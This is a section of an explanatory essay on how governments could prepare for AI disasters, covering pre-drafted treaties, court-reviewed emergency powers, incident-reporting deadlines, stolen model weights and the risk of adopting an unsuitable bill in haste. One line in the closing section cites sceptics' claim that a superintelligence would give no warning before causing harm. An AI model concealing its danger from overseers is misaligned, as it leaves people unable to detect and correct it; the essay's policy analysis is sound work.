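### What governments could prepare

Proposals for preparing fall mostly into draft agreements, emergency powers, reporting duties and the capacity to investigate.

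Chatham House, the British policy institute that published the paper by Wilkinson and colleagues, recommends that officials draft treaties in advance and keep them in reserve. Its example is an American-led draft amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The draft existed for years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The institute suggests settling the main obligations early and dividing the rest into parts, so that negotiators can choose the ones that suit the crisis. It also recommends hotlines between governments and joint rapid-response teams from allied countries' AI safety institutes.

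For domestic emergencies, it recommends powers that take effect under specified conditions and are subject to court review, such as the power to demand a company's data or temporarily restrict a system. China has taken some steps in this direction. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Later guidelines divide the response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery. Zhang and colleagues still consider China's measures for preventing catastrophes underdeveloped.

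Several governments already have reporting deadlines:

- California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents.
- The European Union's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for serious cybersecurity breaches.

A reporting deadline is useful only if the law counts the event as reportable. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that California's law and the EU's AI Act mostly require harm to have happened already. If someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), the theft becomes a critical incident in California only once it has caused death, injury or property damage. By then it may be too late to contain the model, and the developer may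 never learn of the harm. By contrast, World Health Organization rules require even a single case of smallpox to be reported at once.

Gomez and colleagues also designed a system for deciding which incidents need an international response, and tried it on ten real and constructed cases. It escalated five, issued a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. One of the three, a case about military targeting, was discarded because the system follows existing legal exclusions for the military. A strike like the one on the school in Minab could therefore go unreported even under a more demanding system. The researchers chose both the criteria and the cases, so the test is more useful for finding gaps than for measuring how often the system would work.

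Governments also need people who can understand what companies report. CNAS puts the annual budget of the main American centre for testing AI at about $10 million, compared with $88 million for its British counterpart. CNAS also supports a bill that would make incident reports mandatory, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, before the break-in. Investigators would also need companies to keep the relevant records. In August, 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve everything relevant to the incident. A standing duty to keep such records would cost little and not depend on officials asking in time.

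### The danger of a ready but unsuitable bill

A plan prepared before a disaster can be the wrong response to it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government and used the September 11 attacks to justify doing so, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks. They think politicians might use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence, and they would welcome that. This could reasonably lead people who oppose a ban to distrust plans that wait for a crisis.

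Errors in a draft can also spread. The federal draft of June 2026 reused California's thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage. Gomez and colleagues point out that a breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below those thresholds. If Congress passes that text in a hurry after a disaster, it may adopt the same gap.

This objection applies more strongly to detailed remedies than to powers to investigate. A law requiring one kind of shutdown switch could prove useless if the next disaster involves a model running on stolen computers. Powers to obtain records, question staff and briefly suspend a system would be useful after almost any AI disaster. They could still be misused, and they would not by themselves make AI safer, but a government that had them would depend less on the company's account when choosing a remedy.

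### What would favour each side

Future events could show which of these expectations is closest to the truth:

- Optimists would gain support if Congress passed binding limits on developers after an incident with few deaths, or with none. An agreement between the United States and China that both could verify would be stronger evidence, particularly if it came before a disaster.
- Sceptics would gain support if a deadly event that most people blamed on AI led mainly to spending on AI defences, or if each new incident drew less attention than the last. Their claim that a superintelligence would give no warning is different, because nobody could confirm it safely by waiting.
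- The case for preparation would be stronger if governments with reporting duties and investigators established causes sooner after similar incidents, and then chose remedies that fitted those causes. It would be weaker if they had the evidence and still adopted whichever bill was already popular.
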